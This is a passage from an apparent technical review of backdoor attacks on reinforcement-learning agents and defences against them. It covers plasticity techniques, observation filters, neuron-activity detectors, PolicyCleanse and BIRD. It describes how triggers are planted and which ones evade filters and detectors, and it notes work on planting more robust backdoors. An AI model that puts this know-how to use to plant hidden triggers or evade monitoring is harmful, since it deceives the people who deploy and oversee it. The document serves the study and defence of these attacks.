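A stricter requirement of 98% clean success raises the number of steps to roughly 35,000, because the policy spends most of its updates recovering from attack updates. If the observations are identical (e = 0), switching can't separate them, and with an 80% requirement the triggered success rate stays near 20%.

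Wei and colleagues prove that their constrained game is equivalent to the attacker's original problem, but their algorithm finds only a local optimum. Their policy was a table with separate parameters for each of the 36 squares, so the experiment did not test whether switching helps a neural network that uses the same weights for many similar observations.

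## Measured gradients and instability: a study of 14,664 training runs

The two-weight policy shows how clean and triggered updates can cancel, but a real network has thousands of weights and might keep the updates separate. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored networks, recorded how the weights and the curvature of the loss changed, and compared the gradients of individual observations. Few studies of backdoored agents measure training so directly.

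### Nine tasks, 47 backdoors and four attacks

The researchers trained all the agents with PPO on nine simulated control tasks. Four were classic tasks (CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and Pendulum), two were physics tasks (BipedalWalker and Lunar Lander), and three were robot tasks (Hopper, Reacher and Half-Cheetah). The agents had small networks, with three or four layers of 64 units.

Each of the 47 backdoor tasks pairs one or more triggers with target actions. A trigger overwrites one number in the observation with a fixed value. The four attacks were Kiourti and colleagues' fixed-reward attack, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the reward for the target action during training, raising it when the backdoor lags behind and lowering it when clean performance suffers. Ma, Lin and colleagues left out BadRL's trigger tuning to give every attack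 the same triggers. No attack altered more than 0.4% of the training data. Like TooBadRL, all four sometimes overwrote the agent's action with the target action.

The attacks began either at the start of training or after the agent had mastered the clean task. These two start times, eight settings (no technique or one of seven techniques), 47 backdoors, four attacks and three random seeds gave 9,024 runs. Five combinations of techniques added 5,640.

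### Seven techniques for preserving plasticity

The techniques are meant to preserve plasticity, which *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2023) defines as a network's ability to update its predictions in response to new learning signals. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues measured it by copying a network at different points in training and giving each copy 2,000 steps to fit random new targets. Copies from late in training learned more slowly. Reinforcement learning is prone to this loss of plasticity because the targets keep changing as the agent improves.

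In six of the tasks, UNIDOOR's average success with single backdoors was 0.87 when the attack began at the start of training and 0.75 when it began after training. Ma, Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to lost plasticity, which is a trained network's reduced ability to learn something new.

| Technique | What it does |
|---|---|
| Shrink and perturb | Shrinks all weights slightly at each update and adds small random weights |
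| Weight clipping | Keeps every weight within a fixed range |
| Spectral normalization | Limits how much a layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs |
| Weight decay | Penalises large weights |
| Layer normalization | Rescales each layer's outputs to a standard average and spread |
| ReDo | Regularly resets the least active units |
| Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) | Takes the gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flat regions |

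### How backdoor training changed stability

Ma, Lin and colleagues tracked three quantities. The first is weight magnitude, the root mean square of all the weights in the network's linear layers.

The second, effective rank, describes how many directions a layer really uses. A layer's weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the singular values divided by their sum, the effective rank is

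exp(−Σ pₖ·log pₖ).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, because one direction dominates. The researchers calculated the effective rank of the second-to-last layer and divided it by the layer's width.

The third, loss sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It measures the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. For a single weight x with loss ½·λ·x², the sharpness is λ, and a gradient step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training diverges.

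Backdoor training widened the gap between the lowest and highest values of weight magnitude by 99%, of effective rank by 19% and of sharpness by 635%.

These percentages describe extremes, so they don't show how much a typical run changed. Ranges also grow with the number of runs, and the paper doesn't report how many runs each range covers. Suppose the comparison used 27 runs without backdoors (nine tasks with three seeds) and 564 with them (47 backdoors, four attacks and three seeds). If the values were normally distributed, the range would be about 50% wider in the backdoored group even if the backdoors had no effect. This could account for the change in effective rank but probably not for the change in sharpness.

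A few tasks may dominate the sharpness figure, though. For one Hopper backdoor, sharpness ranged from −1.7 to 2.7, while for one Half-Cheetah backdoor it ranged from −25,838 to 36,426.

The large negative values probably come from power iteration, the estimation method, which finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. A value of −25,838 therefore means strong downward curvature. The researchers counted smaller values as flatter when ranking the techniques, so unless they used absolute values, some strongly curved losses would have ranked as the flattest.

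### Gradients for 64 observations

In an example they call typical, Ma, Lin and colleagues computed a gradient for each of 64 observations, one of which contained the trigger, and then the cosine between every pair of gradients. Without any plasticity technique, the triggered observation's gradient was almost at right angles to the others. With spectral normalization, the cosines approached 1.

According to the paper's appendix, these are gradients of the loss with respect to the policy network's weights. The measure comes from Lyle and colleagues, who interpret a negative cosine as interference and a positive one as a sign that learning from one input carries over to another. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) also compares 64 inputs, but uses gradients of the network's outputs. Only loss gradients depend on the rewards, so output gradients can't reveal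 gradient conflict.

In the two-weight example, the cosine between the clean and triggered gradients is also near zero when the trigger is very visible, and a network can easily learn separate weights for such a trigger. The gradients almost oppose each other at e = 0.1, but their cosine is −0.10 at e = 10 and −0.01 at e = 100.

Spectral normalization makes the network's internal responses to different observations more alike, much as reducing e does. If the clean and triggered rewards required opposite outputs, this should have moved the cosine towards −1. It moved towards +1, so the loss must have pushed the output in the same direction for both kinds of observation. This can happen in a single batch, for example if the agent has just been penalised for taking the same action on both kinds.

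It would be surprising across a whole batch, however, because PPO's loss multiplies each gradient by an advantage, and advantages are usually positive for some observations and negative for others. If the output gradients were all aligned, many pairs should have cosines near −1. The appendix doesn't say how the researchers calculated the loss for a single observation. If they left out the advantage, they effectively measured output-gradient similarity, which can't show whether the rewards agree.

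### When shared weights help

These results seem to contradict BadRL, in which Cui and colleagues tune the trigger so that the clean and triggered gradients are more closely related and clean training strengthens the backdoor. Ma, Lin and colleagues argue that aligned gradients make the clean and triggered behaviours share weights, and that shared weights are harder to keep stable.

Bengio and colleagues' rule can reconcile the two arguments. Shared weights help when the clean and triggered rewards push the output in the same direction, and cause conflict when they push it in opposite directions. These directions can change during training, so gradients that agree at one point may conflict later.

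Ma, Lin and colleagues also tested BadRL with its trigger tuning restored, adding the backdoor after clean training. Tuning raised average trigger success from 0.28 to 0.33 in the physics tasks but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.67 in the classic tasks.

The researchers conclude that tuning the trigger reduces conflict and so makes the backdoor less sensitive to plasticity techniques. In four of six comparisons, the technique did reduce trigger success less when the trigger was tuned, but in the other two it had a larger effect. The differences were much smaller than the standard deviations, and the researchers didn't report gradients for this test. The results labelled weight clipping without tuning are identical to the main experiment's results for shrink and perturb, so one set is probably mislabelled.

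### Effects on trigger success and clean performance

When the attack began at the start of training, most techniques made little difference to trigger success. Layer normalization had the largest average effect, a 9% reduction. It lowered trigger success from 0.595 to 0.455 in the robot tasks but raised it slightly in the classic tasks, from 0.698 to 0.720. SAM left trigger success in the robot tasks almost unchanged, at 0.602.

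The effects were larger when the attack began after clean training. In the table below, the clean score is 0 for a random policy and 1 for the target performance. Each figure is an average over the four attacks.

| Technique | Classic: trigger success | Classic: clean score | Physics: trigger success | Physics: clean score | Robots: trigger success | Robots: clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
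| None | 0.736 | 1.000 | 0.234 | 1.000 | 0.178 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.631 | 0.988 | 0.243 | 0.998 | 0.157 | 0.565 |
| Layer normalization | 0.729 | 0.912 | 0.178 | 1.000 | 0.125 | 0.568 |
| Weight clipping | 0.604 | 0.871 | 0.276 | 0.873 | 0.096 | 0.544 |
| SAM | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.295 | 1.000 | 0.326 | 0.814 |

Ma, Lin and colleagues conclude that SAM is the only technique that strengthens backdoors and that the others weaken them to varying degrees. In the robot tasks, SAM improved both trigger success and clean performance, but about three quarters of the gain in trigger success came from Kiourti and colleagues' fixed-reward attack, whose success rate rose from 0.344 to 0.778. SleeperNets became slightly less successful with SAM.

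SAM reduced trigger success in the classic tasks. If the three groups are weighted by their number of backdoor tasks (26, 12 and 9), SAM raises the overall average only from about 0.50 to 0.52.

Weight clipping doesn't weaken backdoors consistently either. In the physics tasks, it raised trigger success and lowered clean performance. When the researchers tried five clipping limits with Kiourti and colleagues' attack, trigger success was between 0.238 and 0.311, compared with 0.184 without clipping. The researchers nevertheless describe this result as evidence that clipping reliably weakens backdoors.

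In training without backdoors, no single technique changed the clean score by more than 0.012. The researchers therefore attribute the larger losses in the table to the techniques' effect on backdoor training. But this comparison covers conventional training, and a technique might do more damage to an agent that is already trained. A better control would continue training such agents on clean data with each technique switched on.

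Combining techniques did not add their protective effects together. Combinations that included SAM reached a trigger success of 0.37 to 0.42 in the robot tasks, more than SAM alone. In the physics tasks, they reached 0.21 to 0.24, about the same as with no technique. Ma, Lin and colleagues use the robot results to develop a conceptual framework for planting more robust backdoors in trained agents.

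### Which explanations the experiments test

The experiments test how switching on a technique affects trigger success, but the explanations for these effects are mostly inferred from other measurements taken during the experiments.

The explanation for weight clipping, shrink and perturb and ReDo is that a backdoor depends on a few weights, which these techniques disturb. In one comparison, a few weights in a backdoored network's second layer were much larger than in a normal network. Removing only those weights and checking whether the backdoor disappears would test this explanation, but the researchers don't report doing so.

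They say that spectral normalization, layer normalization and weight decay compress the network's internal representations. Their evidence is the gradient example, a similar example of unit activity under layer normalization, and a higher effective rank. Limiting the largest singular value makes the smaller ones matter more, so the effective rank can rise even though that may sound like the opposite of compression. The limit also makes the trigger stand out less if the network had been detecting it mainly through one dominant direction.

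Lyle and colleagues give a reason to be careful with explanations of this kind. They trained 128 agents and found that weight size and rank could each correlate positively with plasticity in one setting and negatively in another. They concluded that neither was a consistent cause of plasticity loss, and the same could be true of backdoors.

For SAM, the researchers offer a proof as well as measurements. Let g be the average gradient of a batch, r the part of g at right angles to the backdoor's gradient, λ the curvature in the backdoor's direction, and ρ the distance SAM moves before taking the gradient. SAM then multiplies a triggered observation's influence in the backdoor's direction by

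1 + ρ·λ·|r|²/|g|³.

With ρ = 0.01, λ = 100 and both lengths close to 1, the influence doubles.

The proof assumes that all triggered gradients point in the same direction and that the loss curves upwards in exactly that direction. The algebra isn't specific to backdoors, so a group of clean observations with the same properties would gain influence too. SAM would favour the backdoor only if the loss curved more sharply in its direction. The proof also can't explain why SAM reduced trigger success in the classic tasks.

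The formula predicts little benefit when the clean and triggered gradients nearly oppose each other, because r is then small. For the two-weight policy at e = 0.1, |r|²/|g|² is about 0.02 at the start of training. It would be 1 if the batch gradient were perpendicular to the backdoor's gradient.

### Most of the triggers were extreme

The study provides little evidence about triggers that resemble clean observations, because most of its triggers don't. They follow the settings in *UNIDOOR*, which often set a sensor reading at or beyond its limit. In CartPole, one trigger sets the cart's speed to 100. Another sets its position to −4.8, although the episode normally ends once the cart is 2.4 units from the centre.

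Ma, Zhou and colleagues expect such backdoors to be easier to learn than the clean task, so they delay the attack to stop the backdoor from dominating early training. In the two-weight policy with a faint trigger, the clean task dominated early training instead.

Spectral and layer normalization therefore show what happens when a network processes very different observations more similarly. This differs from starting with similar observations, because normalization can reduce a large difference without removing it, whereas a faint trigger gives the network only a small difference to learn from.

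A few triggers do use ordinary values. One sets MountainCar's position to −0.07, which the car passes whenever it climbs the hill. Another sets Lunar Lander's left-leg contact sensor to 0, which means the leg isn't touching the ground. The sensor is already 0 while the lander is in the air, so the clean and triggered observations are identical then. Separate results for these backdoors would have been useful, but the paper reports averages for each group of tasks.

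Further experiments with two multi-agent games provide limited evidence. Their triggers set one number to 0, which is probably an ordinary value. The experiments used UNIDOOR with two off-policy algorithms, DDPG and MADDPG, and introduced the backdoor from the start.

| Game and algorithm | Trigger success: no technique | Trigger success: layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, DDPG | 0.665 | 0.212 |
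| WorldComm, DDPG | 0.549 | 0.185 |
| Predator-Prey, MADDPG | 0.654 | 0.007 |
| WorldComm, MADDPG | 0.497 | 0.104 |

In the nine main tasks, layer normalization reduced UNIDOOR's average success by at most 0.13 in any group when the attack started at the beginning of training. The reduction may be larger when the trigger value is less extreme, but the algorithms and tasks varied along with the trigger value, so these experiments can't separate their effects.

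### Sharpness as a warning sign

Ma, Lin and colleagues suggest monitoring sharpness during training and treating sudden spikes or drops as possible signs of a backdoor. They haven't built or tested such a detector, so they have no detection rate or false alarm rate to report. They point out that sharpness varies greatly between tasks, which makes it difficult to set a common threshold, and that other causes of abnormal sharpness are poorly understood.

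Sharpness can also change considerably during training without a backdoor, and it can either rise or fall. Lyle and colleagues compared a network trained on changing targets with a copy that took random steps of the same size. The trained network developed much sharper curvature and negative cosines between inputs. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that curvature tends to decrease as networks lose plasticity.

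A user could reduce false alarms by comparing a suspicious run with several trusted runs of the same task. This requires access to the training process, which someone who downloads a finished agent doesn't have. SAM reduced the sharpness of backdoored agents to about 2% of its usual level, while trigger success often stayed the same or rose, so low sharpness doesn't prove that an agent is safe.

Sharpness may also be a poor signal for triggers that resemble clean data. Suppose a critic has two weights like the policy's, predicts w1 + e·w2·z, and trains on the squared error with the trigger in 0.4% of its data. The sharpness is 2 on clean data alone. Adding a trigger with e = 100 raises it to about 80, but a trigger with e = 0.1 leaves it at almost exactly 2. Real networks are more complicated, partly because their units level off at extreme inputs, but some of the sharpness in this study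 may still come from the extreme trigger values, and a natural trigger might not produce it.

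## Defences that look for unusual observations or neuron activity

A user who downloads a finished policy can run it in an environment they trust, though they can't check the sharpness of its training loss. Two kinds of defence use these clean runs to learn what is normal. One filters the observations before the policy receives them, and the other monitors the activity of the network's units. Neither retrains the policy, but they differ in whether the trigger has to look unusual for them to work.

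### Filtering observations

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the filter in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. An observation made of D numbers is a point in D-dimensional space. Clean observations rarely fill this space, because some numbers never change and others always change together.

The defender runs the suspect policy for n clean episodes, takes one observation s from each, and computes the average of s·sᵀ, which is the covariance matrix if the average observation is zero. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions at right angles to each other, and each eigenvalue measures how much clean observations vary along its direction. The d directions with the largest eigenvalues, u₁ to u_d, span the "safe subspace". From then on, the defender replaces every observation s with its projection

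P(s) = (u₁·s)·u₁ + … + (u_d·s)·u_d,

which is the closest point to s in the safe subspace. The policy acts on P(s) and never receives the rest.

### An example with two thermometers

Suppose a policy controls a cooling system using two thermometers in the same room, each showing degrees above or below the usual temperature. The clean observations are (2, 2), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2). Every entry of the covariance matrix is 2.5, so its eigenvalues are 5 for the direction in which both readings rise together and 0 for the direction in which one rises and the other falls. With d = 1, the projection replaces each reading with the average of the two.

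| Change to the clean observation (1, 1) | Triggered observation | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one reading by 1, lower the other by 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Raise one reading by 1 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Raise both readings by 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Raise both readings by 49 | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |

The trigger in the first row lies outside the safe subspace, so the projection removes it completely. Whether the projection removes a change depends only on the change's direction, not its size, so the triggers in the last two rows, which lie inside the subspace, survive unchanged even though a reading of 50 is absurd.

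The filter can therefore remove even an inconspicuous trigger. In the two-weight example, z is always 0 in clean episodes, so the projection sets it to 0 in triggered episodes too, however faint the trigger is.

Conversely, the filter lets through some triggers that clean episodes could never produce. Multiplying every number in a LavaWorld observation by ten leaves it in the safe subspace, at least with the published algorithm, which doesn't subtract the average observation. In Acrobot, the sine and cosine of an angle always lie on a circle, but a circle extends in every direction of the plane, so the filter also accepts impossible pairs inside the circle.

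The filter can also remove useful information. If a warning light never came on during the clean runs, the filter may hide it from the policy when it does.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace and that the backdoored policy is optimal in clean episodes. It also assumes that the policy's action probabilities change by at most L times the distance between two observations. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With enough clean samples, the filtered policy's expected total reward under attack is then very likely to fall short of the best possible by at most

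L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε.

The λs are the eigenvalues of the discarded directions, so the first term is the loss from discarding some normal variation. The second term, ε, covers errors in estimating the subspace. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), and more are needed without a clear gap between the kept and discarded eigenvalues.

The main step of the proof is that if t is a trigger outside the subspace, then P(s + t) = P(s) + P(t) = P(s), so the policy acts exactly as it would without the trigger.

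The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. If L = 1 and the thermometers disagree just enough to give the discarded direction a standard deviation of 0.01, the first term is already 100, so the theorem doesn't rule out any outcome.

Faint triggers weaken it further, because the policy has to change its behaviour over a short distance. To succeed 98% of the time in both kinds of episode, the two-weight policy needs an L of at least 1.9 when e = 1 and at least 19 when e = 0.1. The number of samples needed grows with L², so reducing e from 1 to 0.1 raises it a hundredfold if everything else stays the same.

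### A missing tile in Breakout

Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on two Atari games. In Boxing, the trigger was a value of 255 in a byte of memory that is always zero in clean games. In Breakout, it was a 6-by-6-pixel square near the top left of the playing area. With enough clean samples, the filtered policies played as well with the trigger as the unfiltered ones did without it. This took two dozen samples in Boxing and tens of thousands in Breakout.

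A Breakout observation has 28,224 numbers, and the filter kept about 20,000 directions. It discarded only directions with eigenvalues below 10⁻¹⁰, along which clean frames hardly vary. Keeping too few or too many directions made the filtered policy play worse.

Vyas and colleagues then planted a backdoor in a Breakout agent, with a missing tile as the trigger. Tiles disappear throughout a normal game, so their pixels vary in clean data and the safe subspace includes them. The filter removed a white square in the corner, but with the missing tile, the agent played no better with the filter than without it. Using more samples didn't help, and changing the number of directions made little difference.

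Vyas and colleagues call the missing tile in-distribution, but they also say that the game's rules make it practically impossible in normal play, so it is probably out-of-distribution by Ashcraft and Karra's definition. It evades detection because each of its parts is ordinary, even if the combination is unusual.

The filter was not tested in the lava grid, but it should fail there for the same reason. Lava can appear in many squares of the agent's view, so each change that makes up a cross of lava also occurs in clean rooms. The wall colours in Colorful Memory and the cubes around the robot car vary in clean episodes too.

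### Later tests of the filter

In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested the filter as a baseline for *BehaviorGuard* on backdoors planted with Kiourti and colleagues' method. The table gives average scores.

| Game | Clean: no filter | Clean: filtered | Triggered: no filter | Triggered: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 141 | 825 |

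In Breakout and Seaquest, the filtered agent scored about the same with and without the trigger. The filter seems to have removed most of the trigger's effect, but also information the agent needed to play well. Yu and colleagues blame this loss on projecting every observation.

Too little clean data could also explain the result. The filter appears to have had only ten clean episodes, each at most 2,000 steps long. A subspace estimated from 20,000 observations can't have more than 20,000 dimensions, and many of those would be poorly estimated because consecutive frames are so similar.

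The filter is also slow, because each projection in Breakout can take hundreds of millions of multiplications. In Yu and colleagues' timing test, the filter increased the running time for 1,000 episodes from about 14 minutes to 77.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests a trigger that lies partly inside the safe subspace. The policy helps control a mobile phone network. It receives eight measurements, such as data rate, error rate and signal strength, for each of the last 20 time steps. The trigger makes reception look worse than it is.

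The main test used only the part of the trigger that lay outside the safe subspace. The filter restored all the lost reward, as expected from its design. Later tests used the full trigger with adapted versions of four attacks. The table shows how much of the trigger's length lay outside the subspace and how much of the lost reward each defence restored.

| Attack | Outside the subspace | Restored by projection | Restored by autoencoder |
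|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Inception | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| Kiourti and colleagues | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

If the part of a trigger outside the subspace is 67.4% as long as the whole trigger, then by Pythagoras' theorem the part left after projection is still about 74% as long as the whole. This helps explain why the filter did so badly against SleeperNets.

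The autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs an observation. Uddin and colleagues trained it only on clean data. Unlike a projection, it can learn curved patterns, such as the circle in Acrobot, so it can correct combinations of readings that don't normally occur together. But if it turns apparently poor reception into good reception, it might hide a real fault from the policy. Uddin and colleagues don't report testing for this.

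Both the filter and the autoencoder depend on having data without triggers. When 10% of the data used to estimate the subspace contained the trigger, the share of reward that projection restored against BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the filter then treated the trigger as normal.

### Why the network's activity may reveal more

A policy's output depends only on the activity of the preceding layer. If the policy responds differently to a triggered observation than to the same scene without the trigger, that activity must differ too. A policy that has learned the trigger must therefore represent it somewhere in its neuron activity.

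Training can also make the difference larger. In the two-weight example with e = 0.1, the trigger changes the observation by only 0.1, but a policy that has learned both behaviours has w2 = −80, so its output before the sigmoid changes by 8.

However, a trigger may change the network's activity without making it unusual. If the network treats a cross of lava as another kind of goal, its later layers may respond to the cross much as they respond to the real goal.

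Vyas and colleagues looked for such a difference in Parameterized LavaWorld, with the cross of lava as the trigger. They recorded the activity of 256 units of the backdoored policy network in 1,000 episodes with the goal in view and 1,000 with the trigger in view. Many units responded differently to the goal and the trigger, and some of the differences were large.

Testing 256 units at the 5% significance level would produce about 13 false positives even if there were no real differences, so individual results need some caution. Vyas and colleagues also don't report the same comparison for their normally trained agent, which has to approach the goal and avoid lava, so its units should also respond differently to them. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference comes from the backdoor.

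### A detector trained on clean episodes

The detector needs access to the network's internal activity, but not to examples of the trigger. It records the activity of 64 units over 10,000 clean episodes and finds each unit's normal range. In the best version, a value counts as unusual if it falls below the unit's 2nd percentile or above its 98th. The detector flags an episode if the number of unusual values exceeds a threshold.

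This version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a random triggered episode gets a higher score than a random clean one, was above 0.95 for most of the nine versions. The paper gives the highest value as 0.98 in its results and 0.96 in its introduction.

The researchers picked the best version using triggered episodes, which a defender wouldn't have. This probably matters little, because most versions did well, and a defender can use clean episodes alone to find the threshold that flags 3% of them.

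False alarms are a bigger problem. If one episode in 1,000 is triggered, about 97% of the detector's alarms will be false.

The alarm may also come too late. The detector uses 64 units, but the thresholds went up to 80, so it probably adds up unusual values over several steps. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a human after an alarm, but they did not test whether the alarm comes before the agent enters the lava. Even one triggered step can do serious harm. In a small example from Bharti and colleagues, a single wrong move at the start reduces the agent's total reward from 99 to 1 when γ = 0.99.

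If the count runs over a whole episode, long clean episodes are more likely to cause false alarms, because about 4% of clean values are unusual by construction, or about 2.6 per step for 64 units.

### Rare but harmless situations

The detector can recognise normal variation only if its clean data include it. A harmless situation that occurs once in 100,000 episodes has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in 10,000 clean episodes. If it is missing from those episodes and occurs later, the network may respond in a way the detector has never recorded.

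A different detector, analysed in *PolicyGuard*, has a similar limitation. It measures how uncertain a statistical model is about each of the agent's steps. A theorem in the paper guarantees that this uncertainty vanishes for harmless steps, but only as the number of clean episodes approaches infinity. With limited data, a rare harmless step may look suspicious because the model has seen few similar examples.

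A large enough set of clean data will contain a natural trigger. In Randomized LavaWorld, 10,000 clean episodes would contain about five exact crosses and more than 300 with one square missing. Five episodes would hardly affect the percentiles, but a detector that accepts every observation in its clean data would also accept the trigger. The incomplete crosses could instead cause false alarms, because the network may respond to them much as it responds to the trigger, even when the agent behaves normally.

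Checking units one at a time can also miss a backdoor that depends on an unusual combination of activations. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a formula made of simple logic gates that gives the wrong answer on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate receives each of its possible input patterns at least one time in eight, so no gate receives a rare pattern when the backdoor is active. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes a part that almost never switches on. The formula was built by hand, and a trained network might not hide a backdoor as well.

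Vyas and colleagues tested their detector on one backdoored agent with one kind of trigger. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of it in 2025 or 2026. Yu and colleagues discuss the method but do not include it in their comparison.

### Defence and learnability

Christiano and colleagues also ask when a defender can recognise a trigger that looks completely ordinary. In their game, an attacker chooses a function with yes-or-no answers from a given class. The trigger is then drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, and the attacker chooses a second function from the class that answers differently on the trigger but disagrees with the first on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the first function with a random input or the second with the trigger, and has to tell which. With unlimited computing time, the defender can almost always succeed if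 and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defence learns the received function afresh from its answers on random inputs, checks whether the new version gives the same answer on the suspect input, and takes a majority vote over many repetitions. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class, the class also has an efficient defence, though the reverse isn't always true. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of polynomial size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit to hide the change. The positive results depend on the random choice of trigger, since an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases indistinguishable. The theorem doesn't cover the usual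 setting in reinforcement learning, where attackers choose the trigger and their targets make sequences of decisions that affect later observations.

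## Defences that watch how the policy behaves

However ordinary a trigger looks, the attacker needs it to make the policy do something harmful, so a defender can look for the harm rather than the trigger. Before deployment, some methods try out situations until the policy collapses. Others monitor the policy's actions while it runs.

### An opponent trained to provoke collapse

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) defends against backdoors in competitive games between simulated bodies, where the opponent's moves are the trigger. The defender needs to run the game and receive its observations and rewards, but doesn't need the agent's weights, value function or access to its training.

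This defence freezes the suspect agent and uses PPO to train a second policy as its opponent. In each attempt, the opponent makes a short series of moves (40 steps for ants, 10 for humanoids), and its reward at each step is the negative of the suspect's. It then stops acting for 50 steps while the suspect plays on, because a triggered agent takes a while to fail. The opponent receives a bonus of 1,000 if the suspect does badly enough during this wait, and a penalty of 1,000 otherwise.

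For ants, the researchers define "badly enough" by running 500 games against an inactive opponent. If R is the suspect's total reward with its sign reversed, the threshold is

median(R) + 4 × 1.4826 × median(|R − median(R)|).

For normally distributed data, this is four standard deviations above the typical result. For humanoids, the test is whether the suspect falls over.

The starting position affects whether a trigger works, so the defence repeats the search from different random seeds and classifies an agent as backdoored if any search succeeds. It classified every agent correctly in tests with 50 backdoored and 50 normal agents per game. Individual searches succeeded from at least 11.6% of seeds for ants and 36.6% for humanoids.

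They also report that three seeds were enough to find every backdoor, which can't be true at the bottom of that range. If each seed succeeds 11.6% of the time, three independent seeds have only a 31% chance of finding a trigger, and a 95% chance requires 25 seeds. One full search takes about six hours.

The triggers were random sequences of moves, and most were easy to distinguish from normal play. In the ant race, though, the real trigger lay on the boundary between normal moves and the moves the search had found. The search also had its lowest success rate in that game, which is weak evidence, from one game, that less distinctive triggers are harder to find.

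By contrast, Sumo agents often fell when the opponent made any unfamiliar move, including those of an untrained search policy. Such frequent false activation makes a backdoored agent easy to detect.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the value function

*BIRD*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), needs more access: the policy network, its value function and a clean environment. An attacker who pays the agent for the hidden behaviour also teaches the value function to predict a high reward when the trigger is present. BIRD therefore searches for a change Δ to the observations that maximises

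predicted value with Δ added − λ₁·(total size of Δ) − λ₂·(differences between neighbouring entries of Δ).

The two penalties favour small, solid patches. BIRD then adds Δ to every observation and measures the real reward. If the reward drops by at least 90% of the largest possible difference, BIRD labels the policy backdoored. Chen, Guo and colleagues expect the same search on a normal policy to produce a Δ that helps the agent or has little effect.

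The detector was tested on five backdoored and five normal policies per task. Results are given as F1 scores, which combine the share of backdoors found with the share of alarms that are correct. The score was 1.0 in Space Invaders and in a cooperative combat game. In Qbert it was 0.909, which is consistent with finding all five backdoors and raising one false alarm. In You Shall Not Pass it was 0.667, the same score a detector would get by labelling all ten policies as backdoored.

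The triggers were pixel patches and fixed opponent moves at the start of a game. In Space Invaders, the score stayed between 0.833 and 1.0 across different patch shapes, patch sizes and poisoning rates, but the game itself could not draw any of these patches.

BIRD also depends on how the attacker sets the rewards. In the earlier two-choice example, the inception attack made the target action worth 100 and the alternative 99, so the trigger barely raised the value. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of defences, BIRD restored 88% of lost performance against ordinary attacks but 64% against an inception-type attack.

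BIRD may also label a clean policy backdoored in a natural environment, though nobody has tested this. In a lava room, the change that most increases the predicted value could be a green goal square drawn where there is no goal. A normal agent might walk through lava to reach it, and BIRD would then flag its policy.

### Why training on clean episodes may not remove a backdoor

The obvious remedy for a suspect policy is to train it further in a clean environment. Chen, Guo and colleagues compared this with their own removal method. The table gives average scores, or win rates for the last two games.

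| Game | No trigger, before treatment | Trigger, before treatment | Trigger, after clean fine-tuning | Trigger, after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 11 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 21 | 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.7% | 22.5% | 21.5% | 43.1% |

The two-weight policy shows why fine-tuning can achieve so little. Suppose w1 = 4 and e·w2 = −8, so that the policy succeeds in 98% of clean episodes and the trigger works in 98% of triggered ones. Clean episodes never change w2, because z is 0. They only raise w1, and only slowly, because the policy already performs well. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the trigger's success rate takes about 2,900 steps to fall to 50%, while learning the clean task to 98% from scratch takes about 60. These numbers are the same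 for every e, so in this example a faint trigger is no easier to remove than an obvious one.

Yu and colleagues had better results with further PPO training. The triggered score rose from 33 to 309 in Breakout and from 114 to 752 in Space Invaders, though only from 2.1 to 3.0 in Pong. The amount of training may explain the difference between the two studies, but neither study varied it.

BIRD uses the reconstructed trigger to remove the backdoor. It finds the 10 to 30 units that respond most strongly to this trigger, resets their weights to zero, and retrains the whole policy on the true reward with the trigger present. A limit on how far the action probabilities may move keeps clean performance stable. The reset matters because the reconstructed trigger rarely matches the real one exactly. Without the reset, the win rate under the real trigger in the cooperative game was 6.7% instead of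 90.7%.

Guo and colleagues instead record the agent failing, replace its actions in the recordings with better ones, and train it to imitate a mix of these corrected recordings and normal games. The better actions come from a further search in the simulator, or from a trusted agent if the defender has one. This method beat fine-tuning on normal games by at least three percentage points in every contest.

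### Searching with a tree

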